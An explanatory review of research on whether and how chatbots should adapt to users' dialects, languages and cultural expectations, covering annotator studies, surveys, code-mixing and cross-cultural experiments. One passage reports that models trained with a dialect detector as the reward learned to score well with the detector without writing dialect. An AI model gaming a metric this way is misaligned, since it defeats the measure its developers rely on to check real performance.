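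### Comparing two versions of a reply

The researchers then tested their lists on people who had not helped to make them. Three native speakers of each of six varieties compared 100 pairs of chatbot replies. Each pair had a full version and a restrained version, both with local spelling and vocabulary. The full version also drew on all the grammatical features that users write, while the restrained version drew only on those approved for models. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each result, based on the median of the three ratings.

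| Variety | Restrained preferred | Of which strongly | No preference | Full preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99 | 68 | 0 | 1 |
| Nigerian | 91 | 68 | 1 | 8 |
| Philippine | 88 | 42 | 7 | 5 |
| Australian | 80 | 35 | 19 | 1 |
| Scottish | 74 | 9 | 22 | 4 |
| Indian | 53 | 15 | 41 | 6 |

On average, speakers preferred the restrained version in 81% of pairs and the full version in 4%. The Scottish speakers usually chose the restrained version too, but rarely felt strongly about it. The Indian speakers had no preference in 41% of pairs. They may have minded the extra features less, or many of their pairs may have barely differed, since the system chose features at random and could skip any that didn't fit.

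The speakers mostly objected to informality. An Irish speaker called the full version "too colloquial", and a Scottish speaker wrote that using *like*, *ye* or *youse* is "a behavior that the model should not copy". A Nigerian speaker praised a restrained reply for its "neighbourly" tone and for spelling *organise* correctly.

The instructions may have encouraged these answers. The annotators who rated grammatical features had read that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". In an earlier comparison with a rival system, Trans-EnV, the raters read that users may write nonstandard constructions but that "the model generally should not". Oh and colleagues say they repeated that procedure for the 100 pairs, so the raters of those pairs probably read the same sentence. Anyone who followed that instruction would choose the restrained version, even if they wanted something different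 from their own chatbot.

The full version was also easy to beat, because a feature rated 3 had a 60% chance of selection in any conversation, so many features appeared together. In one Australian example, the chatbot recommends roadside restaurants as "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals". The speakers may have been rejecting the number of features, and might have accepted a single *youse*.

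The restrained version also had some of this problem. It dropped *like* and *most best* from the same reply but still opened with "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!"

A more useful test would have compared the restrained version with one that had local spelling and vocabulary but standard grammar, which the researchers had already produced for their other tests. Without this comparison, the results show that people want less dialect grammar than the full version contained, but not whether they want any.

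No one compared local spelling and vocabulary with plain American English. The closest test compared DialectLLM with Trans-EnV. Raters preferred DialectLLM's replies about 99% of the time and often praised their local words and spellings. But Trans-EnV's version of the Australian reply begins "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!", which is so unnatural that raters would prefer almost any alternative.

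### Local words without local grammar

Even with these weaknesses, the study shows that "producing dialect" involves several choices. Respondents to the German survey could only be for or against dialect as a whole in an assistant's replies. Some opponents might have been happy with a few regional words in otherwise standard sentences. An Austrian might well prefer *Jänner* to *Januar* for January without wanting a chatbot to write the way she talks.

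But annotators who accept *colour*, which Australian schools teach, and reject *youse*, which they don't, may be asking for the standard English of their own country rather than treating the layers differently. If so, they should also accept locally standard grammar, such as "different to", and reject respellings such as *figger*, which Finch and colleagues' AAE chatbot used. In vocabulary, they should accept *car park*, which is neutral in Australia, and reject *chockers* (crammed full), which is slang, though the restrained reply above used both.

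Kou and colleagues face the same difficulty in their study of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In all ten families of open models they studied, this training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They caution that the British and Australian features have higher status and are also spellings rather than grammar or vocabulary, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

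Singlish particles such as *lah* suggest that status affects which dialect features are accepted. They are vocabulary, so grammar doesn't explain why training pushed them in the opposite direction from British spelling in seven of the ten model families. This is evidence of what training rewards, which may differ from what users want.

Deployed chatbots also depart from the pattern with Nigerian Pidgin, which has low status and a grammar far from standard English. The five chatbots that hardly ever matched AAE in Kou and colleagues' tests partly matched Pidgin, with scores between 0.12 and 0.50 out of 1. It is unknown whether Nigerians welcome such replies, since the Nigerian annotators for DialectLLM judged Nigerian English rather than Pidgin.

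The two lists also don't settle what a system should do when it writes on the user's behalf, because the annotators gave one answer per feature for all purposes. A feature can be wrong in a chatbot's own reply but right in a text message that it drafts for someone. Most of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents were open to AAE when a tool completes their texts. The list of features that users write, including *like*, may be the better guide for that task.

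### Why counting features doesn't work

A developer might train a model to use as many features as possible from an approved list. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with the eWAVE atlas in *DiaLLM*, an unrelated project with a similar name. They trained small open models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, partly by rewarding them when an automatic detector found the atlas's features in their replies.

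Of the three training methods, the one that scored highest with the dialect detector produced the replies that people judged least dialectal. By a separate count, its replies also contained the fewest recognisable dialect markers in two of the three model families. The models had apparently learned to score well with the detector instead of writing in the dialect.

Painter and colleagues partly blame the atlas, which records that a feature exists but not whether people associate it with a place. Context also matters. One of their models, trained for Northern British English, wrote about decisions that "align with me core values". *Me* for *my* is genuine Northern English, but it sounds odd in management jargon.

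Only two speakers judged the replies in each variety, and their agreement was modest (close to chance for Australian English). They judged how dialectal the replies were, not whether they would want them.

### How well models recognise a variety

A model has to identify a user's dialect before it can adapt to it. For example, an American who asks a shopping assistant for white pants in medium wants trousers, while a Briton probably wants underwear.

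Oh and colleagues gave 17 models conversations of one to eight exchanges and asked them to choose among the nine varieties. Even the best model averaged under 70%. Always answering "British" would have scored 26% on the longest conversations and 37% on the shortest, because many of the shortest were equally valid in several varieties.

Canadian English was the hardest variety for the models to identify. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time. The largest Qwen3 model identified it correctly 15% of the time and labelled it American 69% of the time. Models also tended to mistake Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British.

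All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do considerably better, but nobody appears to have published their results on the same test.

Training a small Qwen3 model on DialectLLM's conversations raised its accuracy at identifying the dialect of single exchanges from about 30% to about 90%, above that of the much larger models. However, the test text came from the same system as the training text. On conversations from the International Corpus of English, a collection of real speech and writing, training raised accuracy from 44% to 90% for Indian English but only from 11% to 28% for Australian English, and the trained model labelled about half of the Australian conversations British.

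Some of these errors are hard to avoid because a short message may contain nothing that distinguishes similar dialects. Australians and Britons share most of their spelling, and the word *wee*, which the model treated as a sign of Scottish English, is also common in Ireland.

Treating each country as one dialect hides the differences within it. A Texan and a speaker of African American English from Detroit both count as American, and someone from Leeds who says "me parcel" for "my parcel" is grouped with Londoners as British. A model could identify a user's country correctly and still offer features that nobody in their town uses. This matters more for grammar and everyday words than for spelling, which is mostly uniform within a country.

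## Multilingual communities and the choice of language

Oh and colleagues' annotators chose between forms of English, but in much of the world people choose between whole languages, often several times a day. An Indonesian may speak Javanese at home and Indonesian at the bank, and a student in Curaçao may use four languages in one morning. When a person speaks several languages, it isn't obvious which one a chatbot should adapt to.

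### Local languages in Indonesia

Indonesia has more than 700 local languages alongside its national language, Indonesian. For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) surveyed speakers of local languages online in late 2024. They received 861 responses and kept the 811 from people who passed attention checks. The respondents came from 35 of the 38 provinces and spoke 70 local languages.

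The researchers spread the questionnaire through their professional networks, which included language teachers, journalists and ambassadors for local languages. About 83% of respondents had a university degree. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who care about local languages and people who are at ease in Indonesian.

Respondents rated how important each tool would be for their local language, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

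importance score = (3 × "very important" + 2 × "important" + 1 × "not very important") ÷ (3 × all answers)

| Tool for the local language | Importance score | "Very important" or "important" |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 0.86 | 94% |
| Machine translation | 0.77 | Different question |
| Spelling and grammar checker | 0.70 | 75% |
| Text-to-speech | 0.68 | 76% |
| Speech-to-text | 0.68 | 74% |
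| Digital assistant | 0.66 | 72% |

(The percentages cover all 861 responses, the scores only the valid ones.)

Search engines ranked first, whereas German dialect speakers were evenly split on them. But differences in the questions may have affected the ranking. Respondents rated how important most tools were "for your needs", but for search they rated how important it was for regional languages. Someone who always searches in Indonesian could still rate search as very important for regional languages. The translation score isn't strictly comparable either, because the researchers derived it from the number of uses a person ticked.

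Digital assistants ranked last, but 72% of respondents still considered them important, so the low rank doesn't mean low demand. Asked what they would use such an assistant for, 70% chose finding information and 60% chose learning, while only 22% chose health advice and 17% personal problems. People may want their home language most for intimate matters but not want to discuss those matters with a machine in any language.

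Al Kautsar and colleagues asked people which directions of translation were important to them, allowing several answers. This is the closest evidence on language choice, since the study did not ask people to choose between a tool in their local language and the same tool in Indonesian. Translation from a local language into Indonesian was important to 72%, and the reverse to 53%. The gap was much larger for foreign languages, with 43% wanting translation from a local language into a foreign one and only 4% wanting the reverse, presumably because people would rather read foreign material in Indonesian.

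This looks like the German preference for dialect input over dialect output, but the reason may be different. About 88% of the respondents said they often met people whose regional language they couldn't understand. Someone who wants translation into Indonesian may be thinking of her neighbours' language instead of her own.

A chatbot replying in a local language would also have to choose a level of politeness, usually without knowing the user's age. About 93% of respondents said their language had such levels, with different words for peers and for older people. The German speakers didn't face this choice to the same degree.

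Interest also depended on how endangered the language was. The 196 respondents who spoke a threatened language rated assistants about 9% higher than the sample as a whole, and Low German speakers were also enthusiastic. But the 17 who spoke a nearly extinct language rated most tools far below average, and grammar checkers 35% below. Although that group is too small to establish much, Al Kautsar and colleagues also interviewed an official responsible for language revitalisation, who described a community that had turned down the government's help. Only five pairs of siblings still understood some of its language, Beilel, and they communicated in Kabola, another local language. So the threat of losing a language may make people want technology for it, but only while they can still imagine using the language.

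### Creoles and the prestige language

A creole is a language that grew out of contact between speakers of several languages, often under colonial rule or slavery. Its speakers usually live alongside a language with higher status and much better technology, such as French in Haiti or English in Hawaii. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 creole speakers and talked to experts, including linguists and people who work in language schools. They asked whether people wanted technology for these languages at all. The answers ranged from "Yes!" to "Why would you waste time doing that?!"

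Demand for language technology in a community's own language depended largely on how well the wider community knew the prestige language. Demand for Haitian Creole technology was high because only a limited part of Haiti's population speaks French and people use Creole for most of daily life. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all of whom are highly proficient in English, struggled to think of a use for separate Pidgin tools.

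Hawaiian Pidgin speakers complained that satnavs failed to recognise their accents and mispronounced local street names. An English satnav that handled both would solve these problems without a Pidgin version. Lent and colleagues report that creole speakers sometimes prefer such an extension of existing technology to a separate creole system. Without any adaptation, autocorrect for English or French keeps changing creole words in people's text messages.

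Fluency in a prestige language doesn't fully explain how much demand there is for technology in a creole. Most speakers of Papiamento, the creole of Aruba, and of Singlish also know a prestige language well, but Papiamento has official recognition, while Singapore's government has campaigned against Singlish. Lent and colleagues found more demand for technology among Papiamento speakers, and think that Singlish tools would suit informal uses such as chat. They therefore propose that demand depends on whether the community is multilingual, how well it knows the prestige language, and how far society accepts the creole. This is a sensible way to organise the cases, but they placed only six creoles on their scale, which is too few to show how much each factor matters.

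Demand also varied between tools. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed spelling checkers, and Haiti has had an academy for the language since 2014. Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not want them because they valued the freedom to vary their spelling, much like the German dialect speakers who opposed a standard spelling.

The survey has two weaknesses that bias its results in opposite directions. The researchers recruited through Twitter and Reddit posts in English and French, which excluded people who speak only a creole and presumably need creole technology most. They also gave the full survey only to people with a particular interest in the subject. The comparison is between communities, so it doesn't show that a Haitian who speaks French wants Creole tools less than her neighbour who doesn't.

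Language models can now write Haitian Creole, but *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) found that they sometimes gave Haitian places their names in French, the prestige language. They could also get the name of a dish wrong, using *diri ak pwa*, which is correct Creole for "rice and beans", instead of *diri kole*, the name of the Haitian dish. A user who speaks only Creole may have more trouble with these errors than one who also knows French.

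### Asking speakers of Aboriginal English

Most Indigenous people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, a group of varieties that developed after British colonisation. Its speakers say *aks* for "ask" and use double subjects, as in "My niece, she did it." Some also use words from older languages, such as *dardy* ("good") from Nyungar. Its lighter forms resemble mainstream Australian English on the surface, but speakers of standard English can hardly understand the heaviest ones.

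Researchers who build technology for Indigenous people usually concentrate on ancestral languages, those spoken before colonisation. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, think this neglects how people speak today, and that technology should support whichever variety an Indigenous person prefers, including a form of English. This usefully corrects the idea that adapting to a culture means adapting to its oldest or most distinctive language.

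They are working on speech recognition, which fits what is known about demand. Aboriginal English is mainly oral and has no national spelling, and Lent and colleagues found that creole speakers wanted speech technology most. Better recognition could help people deal with businesses and public services. It could also matter for identity, because a person who always has to switch to mainstream English may conclude that the technology was not designed for her.

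According to Hutchinson and colleagues, Indigenous people tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive, and may say yes to a non-Indigenous questioner even when the question isn't clear to them. A questionnaire like those in Germany and Indonesia could therefore produce many yes answers that reveal little about what speakers want. Hutchinson and colleagues describe an alternative called yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling, usually in a group. It should give more honest answers, but not percentages comparable with those from other countries. The dislike of direct questions could also make a voice assistant that keeps asking "Did you mean…?" unpleasant to use.

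Many Australians take Aboriginal English for bad English, and its speakers face discrimination in schools and courts. A transcript that reproduces every feature of a speaker's English might expose her to that prejudice, but silently rewriting her words treats them as errors.

Indigenous people rarely start language technology projects, set their goals or control the budgets. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that companies can advertise community participation without giving the community any say. The warning applies to their own project too, since Hutchinson works at Google Research. Co-author Glenys Collard is Nyungar and has led earlier research with Aboriginal communities. Her involvement is a good sign, but it doesn't show who controls the recordings or the finished system.

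### When fluency becomes a risk

If people who know a prestige language well have less need for tools in their own language, a developer might reasonably serve them last. Platzgummer and colleagues compare two cases that show when this decision is safe.

In South Tyrol, about 300,000 people speak German dialects every day. The Fascist government once suppressed German there, but since the autonomy arrangements of 1972 it has gradually gained equal standing with Italian. Dialect speakers generally consider themselves proficient in Standard German. Platzgummer and colleagues expect them to use it with machines and see little danger that this would weaken the dialects.

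The one local project they found that responded to a concrete demand is consistent with this. Its developers adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, to South Tyrolean dialects and reduced its word error rate from 56% to 12%. The system turns spoken dialect into written Standard German, and a heritage project uses it for archive recordings.

More than 40 million people speak Kurdish, mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Turkey banned its public use from 1923 to 1991, and other states pushed Persian or Arabic in its place. In some regions, parents now speak the state language to their children. Central and Northern Kurdish have official support in some places, and Google's and Microsoft's translation services include them. Southern Kurdish has no official support, and neither company's service includes it.

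Platzgummer and colleagues think that offering Southern Kurdish speakers a system built for Central Kurdish would split the community, with some people adopting Central Kurdish online and others switching entirely to Persian or Arabic there. Most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know one of those languages well. They could therefore manage without Kurdish technology, just as South Tyroleans can manage without dialect technology, but for Southern Kurdish speakers this could help displace their language.

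The difference lies partly in which language people would use instead. For South Tyroleans, it is another form of German. For a Southern Kurdish speaker in Iran, the convenient alternative is Persian, the language of a state that has tried to assimilate Kurds. Platzgummer and colleagues base this comparison on the history and status of the varieties and did not survey speakers. Some Southern Kurdish speakers may be happy to use Persian with a chatbot. But even if most are, their individual choices could add up to a loss that few of them wanted.

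### Four languages and a chatbot

The studies so far rely on what people say or on what researchers expect of them. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed which languages multilingual people chose when talking to a chatbot. Their 42 participants were students at the universities of Curaçao and Aruba, and 88% came from those two islands. People there commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and a creole called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The two islands spell the creole differently, but the researchers counted it as one language.

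Most of the students said they mainly used Papiamentu with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch at university (60%). With AI systems, 67% said they mainly used English, which was not the leading language in any of the other settings.

Each student had two five-minute typed conversations, the first about university life and the second about local food and culture. The researchers had told students that they could write in any language and switch whenever they liked. The chatbot always opened in English but didn't tell students which language to use. It had instructions to reply entirely in the language of the student's latest message. Students talked to either GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, depending on the day.

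| Students | Dutch or English: university / culture | Papiamentu or Spanish: university / culture |
|---|---|---|
| All (42) | 78% / 67% | 15% / 24% |
| With GPT-5.5 (18) | 92% / 72% | 3% / 22% |
| With Llama 4 Maverick (24) | 68% / 64% | 24% / 25% |

English dominated both conversations. On average, students used more Papiamentu and Spanish when they talked about food and culture, but the change was statistically significant only in the GPT-5.5 group. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 encouraged them to switch, because the researchers didn't assign students to the models at random. The Llama group also wrote much more Papiamentu and Spanish from the start, so it had less reason to change.

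The culture conversation always came second, so some students may have switched languages because they had got used to the chatbot rather than because of the topic. Varying the order would have separated these two explanations. The same problem affects a comparison group of 20 international medical students in Curaçao, who wrote 99% of their messages in English in the first conversation and 87% in the second, when they also used languages such as Urdu and Punjabi.

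The English greeting probably encouraged students who speak Papiamentu with their friends to use English with the machine, since people tend to answer in the language in which they are addressed. But the greeting can't easily explain why two-thirds of the students said they used English with AI in general. Bush and colleagues suggest that students expect better results in English. Students who were more familiar with AI switched languages less, which fits this explanation, but that analysis covered only 35 people and can't establish the cause.

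Their caution was sometimes justified. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese *pastechi*, a local pastry. The chatbot answered in Spanish, perhaps because the two languages look similar in a short message. The student then had to use English to tell it to speak Papiamentu. A simple count of messages would record that request as a choice of English, even though the student clearly wanted Papiamentu.

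The figures are therefore weak evidence that students prefer English. A lack of interest in Papiamentu technology is also an unlikely explanation for them, since Lent and colleagues found clear demand among its speakers. Of the 64 students who started, 22 dropped out, and we do not know how they would have behaved. A longer study with a chatbot that opened in Papiamentu and wrote it well would be a better test.

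The researchers had expected students to feel more comfortable switching languages with a person than with a chatbot, but found no clear evidence of this. Students gave almost unrelated answers to two statements meant to be opposites, so the question may not have measured anything consistent.

### Chatbots that mix languages

Many multilingual people also combine languages within a sentence. The students did so in only 13 of their 479 messages. One wrote in Papiamentu about wanting to become a teacher and perhaps a head of school, but switched to Dutch for "policy" and "education inspection", which are terms from Dutch-language administration.

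Earlier experiments suggest that people like chatbots that mix languages. In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had Hindi–English bilinguals talk to three versions of a chatbot, which a person helped run behind the scenes. One version never mixed the languages and one always did. The third used a few mixed phrases and continued only if the user mixed too. Users strongly preferred the chatbots that could mix, and those who rated mixing highly tended to copy it. Bush and colleagues describe the third approach as low-risk, which makes sense because a user who dislikes mixing can stop it by not joining in.

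These results are compatible with the low rate of mixing in the Caribbean. Bush and colleagues had told their chatbot to use one language per reply. It didn't always do so, and at least one reply combined Dutch and Papiamentu, but students still saw less mixing they could copy than users of Bawa and colleagues' mixing chatbots did. Habits may also differ between communities, and people generally mix less within a message when they type than when they speak.

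Mixed speech has rules, as dialects do, and people notice when a chatbot breaks them. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), Spanish–English bilinguals worked with a chatbot on a map task. They generally enjoyed its mixing of the two languages when it was predictable, but they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the chatbot switched at random or produced phrases such as *la fork*. A bilingual speaker would be unlikely to say *la fork*, because the Spanish word for "fork" is masculine and *la* is feminine.

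The choice of language can also express emotion. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) cites research on 430,000 tweets by Hindi–English bilinguals, who preferred Hindi for expressing negative sentiment. Later work found that they also preferred it for swearing. A chatbot that always replies in the language of the user's message might therefore answer an angry message in the language the user prefers for expressing anger, which the user may not want.

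Multilingual users may care more about whether an agent understands their mixed speech than about whether it mixes languages itself. Bush and colleagues cite 2023 interviews and workshops by Choi and others in which multilingual participants expressed this preference. The participants also wanted to know in advance which languages the agent could handle.

### Which Arabic?

Arabic speakers have at least two varieties to choose from. They read and write Modern Standard Arabic, which schools and the news media use, and mostly speak a regional dialect. Many also know English or French. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, points out that the same person might want technology to use Standard Arabic in one situation, a dialect in another and a foreign language in a third. He calls for a study of these preferences, modelled partly on the German survey.

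No such study appears to have come out since. The nearest is *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), which surveyed people from five Arab countries about writing Arabic in Latin letters. The habit is generally declining and varies by country. Eight Egyptian and nine Tunisian respondents had never written that way, compared with three or fewer in each of the other countries. But the questions concerned messages between people, and the alphabet someone uses with a friend is weak evidence of which variety they want from a chatbot.

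Developers have relied on their own assumptions about what users want. *Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025) identified ten educational chatbots. Almost all used Standard Arabic, and only one supported a dialect, Saudi Arabic. Keleg gives an example of the reverse assumption, in which researchers adapting a set of exam questions to Moroccan Arabic left out those they considered too technical for a model that answers in that dialect. Nobody has checked whether either decision matches users' preferences.

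The evidence on what models can do is better. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), by Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, presents 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each written in both Standard Arabic and a local dialect. Models had to pick the culturally suitable reply from three options. GPT-5 chose correctly about 95% of the time in dialect and 94% in Standard Arabic.

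The researchers then told the models to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, and used a language identification program to check their replies. The program matched GPT-5's replies to the right country only 45% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 50% of the time.

These percentages exaggerate the gap, both because choosing one of three replies is easier than writing one and because the program makes mistakes. Even when GPT-5 had to write Standard Arabic, the program recognised only 72% of its replies as such. MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) reports that the program never matched a GPT-5 reply to the right dialect for the United Arab Emirates, Libya, Sudan or Yemen. These four zero scores look more like a problem with the program's categories than a complete failure by the model. GPT-5's excellent rating for quality isn't much reassurance,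 because the researchers had GPT-5 rate the replies, including its own.

The gap is clearer in a smaller Arabic model, Hala-9B. It picked the right dialect reply 73% of the time, but when Hala-9B had to write in dialect, the program matched under 2% of the model's replies to the right country. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write dialect better.

Extra training helped some dialects more than others. According to MBZUAI, it raised one model's score for Moroccan Arabic, which has a very distinctive vocabulary, from 18% to 56%. Replies in Syrian Arabic kept drifting towards a general Levantine Arabic or back to Standard Arabic. A Syrian who asks for her own dialect may therefore get a reply that sounds roughly regional but doesn't match the dialect of any particular place. Researchers would need to ask users whether they prefer that to Standard Arabic.

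## How people in different cultures want an AI to behave

A chatbot can answer in the right language and still behave in a way that feels foreign. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who ask AI for advice on dealing with others, quotes a Chinese participant who found ChatGPT straightforward and Western because it encouraged her to say what she wanted. She thought Eastern people were often reserved or indirect. This is one person's impression, but other researchers have tried to measure how much groups differ in the manner, role and content they want from an AI.

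### Control and connection

Psychologists often distinguish between independent and interdependent views of the self. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to change those surroundings to suit their goals, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research associates the independent view mainly with European Americans, the interdependent view mainly with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans.

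Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, extended this theory to AI by treating AI as part of a person's surroundings. If the theory is right, people with an independent view should want to control an AI, while people with an interdependent view should care more about feeling connected to it and mind less if it has a will of its own.

The researchers first checked their starting assumption by asking 373 people to choose their ideal from seven pictures of a person and an environment influencing each other. The pictures ranged from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The average choice was 4.5 for European Americans, 4.2 for African Americans and 3.6 for Chinese participants.

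For the main survey, they analysed answers from 348 other people. Each read about one of six imagined future systems, such as an AI that runs a household, one that helps people learn or one that detects errors on an assembly line. Respondents rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it, then chose the description that better fitted their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The table shows the two ratings and five of the choices.

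| | European American (127) | African American (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| AI should have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| AI should behave differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

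The difference between European American and Chinese respondents works out to about *d* = 0.5 for control, 1.2 for connection and 1.6 for the nine choices combined. The last two are far larger than most of the differences in the dialect experiments.

Chinese respondents rated control over AI almost as highly as connection with it, and across all respondents the two preferences had only a weak negative correlation (−0.24). African Americans rated control similarly to European Americans, but their ratings of connection fell between those of European Americans and Chinese respondents. A setting for "American users" would therefore average over two groups whose ratings of connection differ by half a point on a five-point scale.

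In the last row of the table, most Chinese respondents wanted an AI that changes its behaviour with the situation, while most Americans in both groups wanted a consistent one. Cultures may therefore differ in how much adaptation people want. But the question is ambiguous, since someone who has just read about a factory system may take "consistent" to mean "reliable".

Rating habits can't explain most of these results. If Chinese raters favour the middle of a scale, that might explain some of the gap in control, but not why their average for connection was well above the midpoint while the European American average was below it. The paired descriptions also had no middle option. The groups differed in age, gender and income, but the results held when Ge and colleagues controlled for these. A third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, compared with about one in eight of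 the Americans, but including those who failed did not change the results.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the differences. Ge and colleagues measured views of the self in one group of people and wishes about AI in another, so the survey can't show whether the people with the most interdependent views most wanted a connection. Chinese and American respondents may also have had different experiences with technology companies, or different ideas about what a "connection" with an AI would involve.

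### Companionship and business emails

Later work on companionship found a similar pattern. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* summarises research by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. People in East Asia are more familiar with social chatbots, but this did not fully explain the difference in attitudes. Like Ge and colleagues' respondents, the participants reacted to imagined situations.

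*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports how much of each AI draft Japanese and American participants kept when they edited it. Some drafts were high-context, meaning that they left more unsaid and relied on shared understanding, and others were more direct. On a scale where higher scores mean that people kept more, Japanese participants averaged 0.90 for the high-context drafts and 0.87 for the direct ones. Americans averaged about 0.94 for both, with no significant difference between the styles.

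The Japanese participants relied slightly more on drafts in the style associated with their culture, whereas AAE speakers in Basoah and colleagues' quiz accepted slightly fewer suggestions in their own sociolect. The tasks were very different, but prestige may help explain the contrast. A Japanese manager presumably expects the high-context style in a business email, so using it makes the sender look competent, but an American manager may hold AAE against the sender. Adapting to a user's culture is an easier choice when it also follows the norms of powerful people in that culture.

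Both groups also kept most of every draft, including those in the less familiar style. If a model writes all its emails in an American style, many Japanese users will probably send them with small changes, so their correspondence would become more direct even though they never asked for that.

People may be less willing to accept an AI's wording for personal matters. The interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* appreciated AI's polite, formal text for distant relationships, such as those with colleagues or tutors. For more personal problems, they generally preferred to take ideas from the AI and find their own words. So a chatbot that helps someone apologise to a sister may not need to imitate how the family talks.

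### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested humanlike design in real conversations. The results for Japan do not fit the expectation that people in East Asia, if they want more connection with AI, would welcome a chatbot that behaves like a person.

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, mostly about everyday topics such as food. They rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 4.0 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.3 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea therefore resembled the two Western countries, so the results do not fit a simple contrast between East and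 West. The study did not include China because people there could not access the model.

About 76% of all participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. When asked what had made it seem human or not, they mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether it understood their perspective and how fast it replied. Hardly anyone brought up consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly. This is a reason for caution about surveys like Ge and colleagues', because people will readily answer a question about an AI's feelings even if feelings aren't what they notice when they use one.

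The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States). Participants talked to one of four chatbots, which combined a low or high level of two kinds of human-likeness:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, quick and regular replies | Human emoji, a local first name, colloquial tone with emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
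| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks personal follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

The version that was high on both seemed more humanlike overall than the version that was low on both, by about 0.4 points out of 5. It also led people to send more messages (*d* = 0.25). However, the chatbot wrote more in the humanlike versions, and its longer replies may have prompted users to write more.

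In a game where participants decided how many of their points to entrust to the AI, the difference in trust between the least and most humanlike versions was practically zero (*d* = 0.002). Participants also found the humanlike chatbot no more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people trust an AI when they think it is capable and shares their goals, and a friendly manner doesn't establish either. A chat about cooking also gives people little reason to care whether they can trust the answer, so the result may not carry over to medical or financial advice.

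These averages concealed differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the AI again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had humanlike features such as emojis and a first name but lacked warmth, so this result doesn't show that Japanese users dislike humanlike chatbots in general.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that people in Japan may be more familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. More simply, the chatbot may have been rude. Japanese marks politeness in its grammar, and a stranger who uses colloquial language and emojis but shows no interest in the other person could easily offend. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed tone, name, emoji and timing together.

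The results for single countries are also much less certain than the overall ones. Each version had only about 100 participants per country. With six countries, six outcomes and three humanlike versions, there were 108 comparisons, and about five would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, although they state more confidently in their abstract that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. Repeating the experiment in Brazil and Japan, with more people and a few predictions fixed in advance, would test whether the contrast is real.

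### Differences within a culture

An average for a country or group may conceal large differences between its members. One way to measure this is eta squared (η²), the share of all the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups:

η² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation among respondents

In Ge and colleagues' main survey, cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation (η²) in how much control people wanted, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. On all three measures, most of the variation was among people in the same group.

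Some of that remaining variation reflects differences between the systems respondents read about, rather than personal taste. The same person may want more connection with an AI that looks after her health than with one that checks factory parts. Answers to a single question also contain some noise. But the groups clearly overlap. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would want more connection with AI than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about one time in five.

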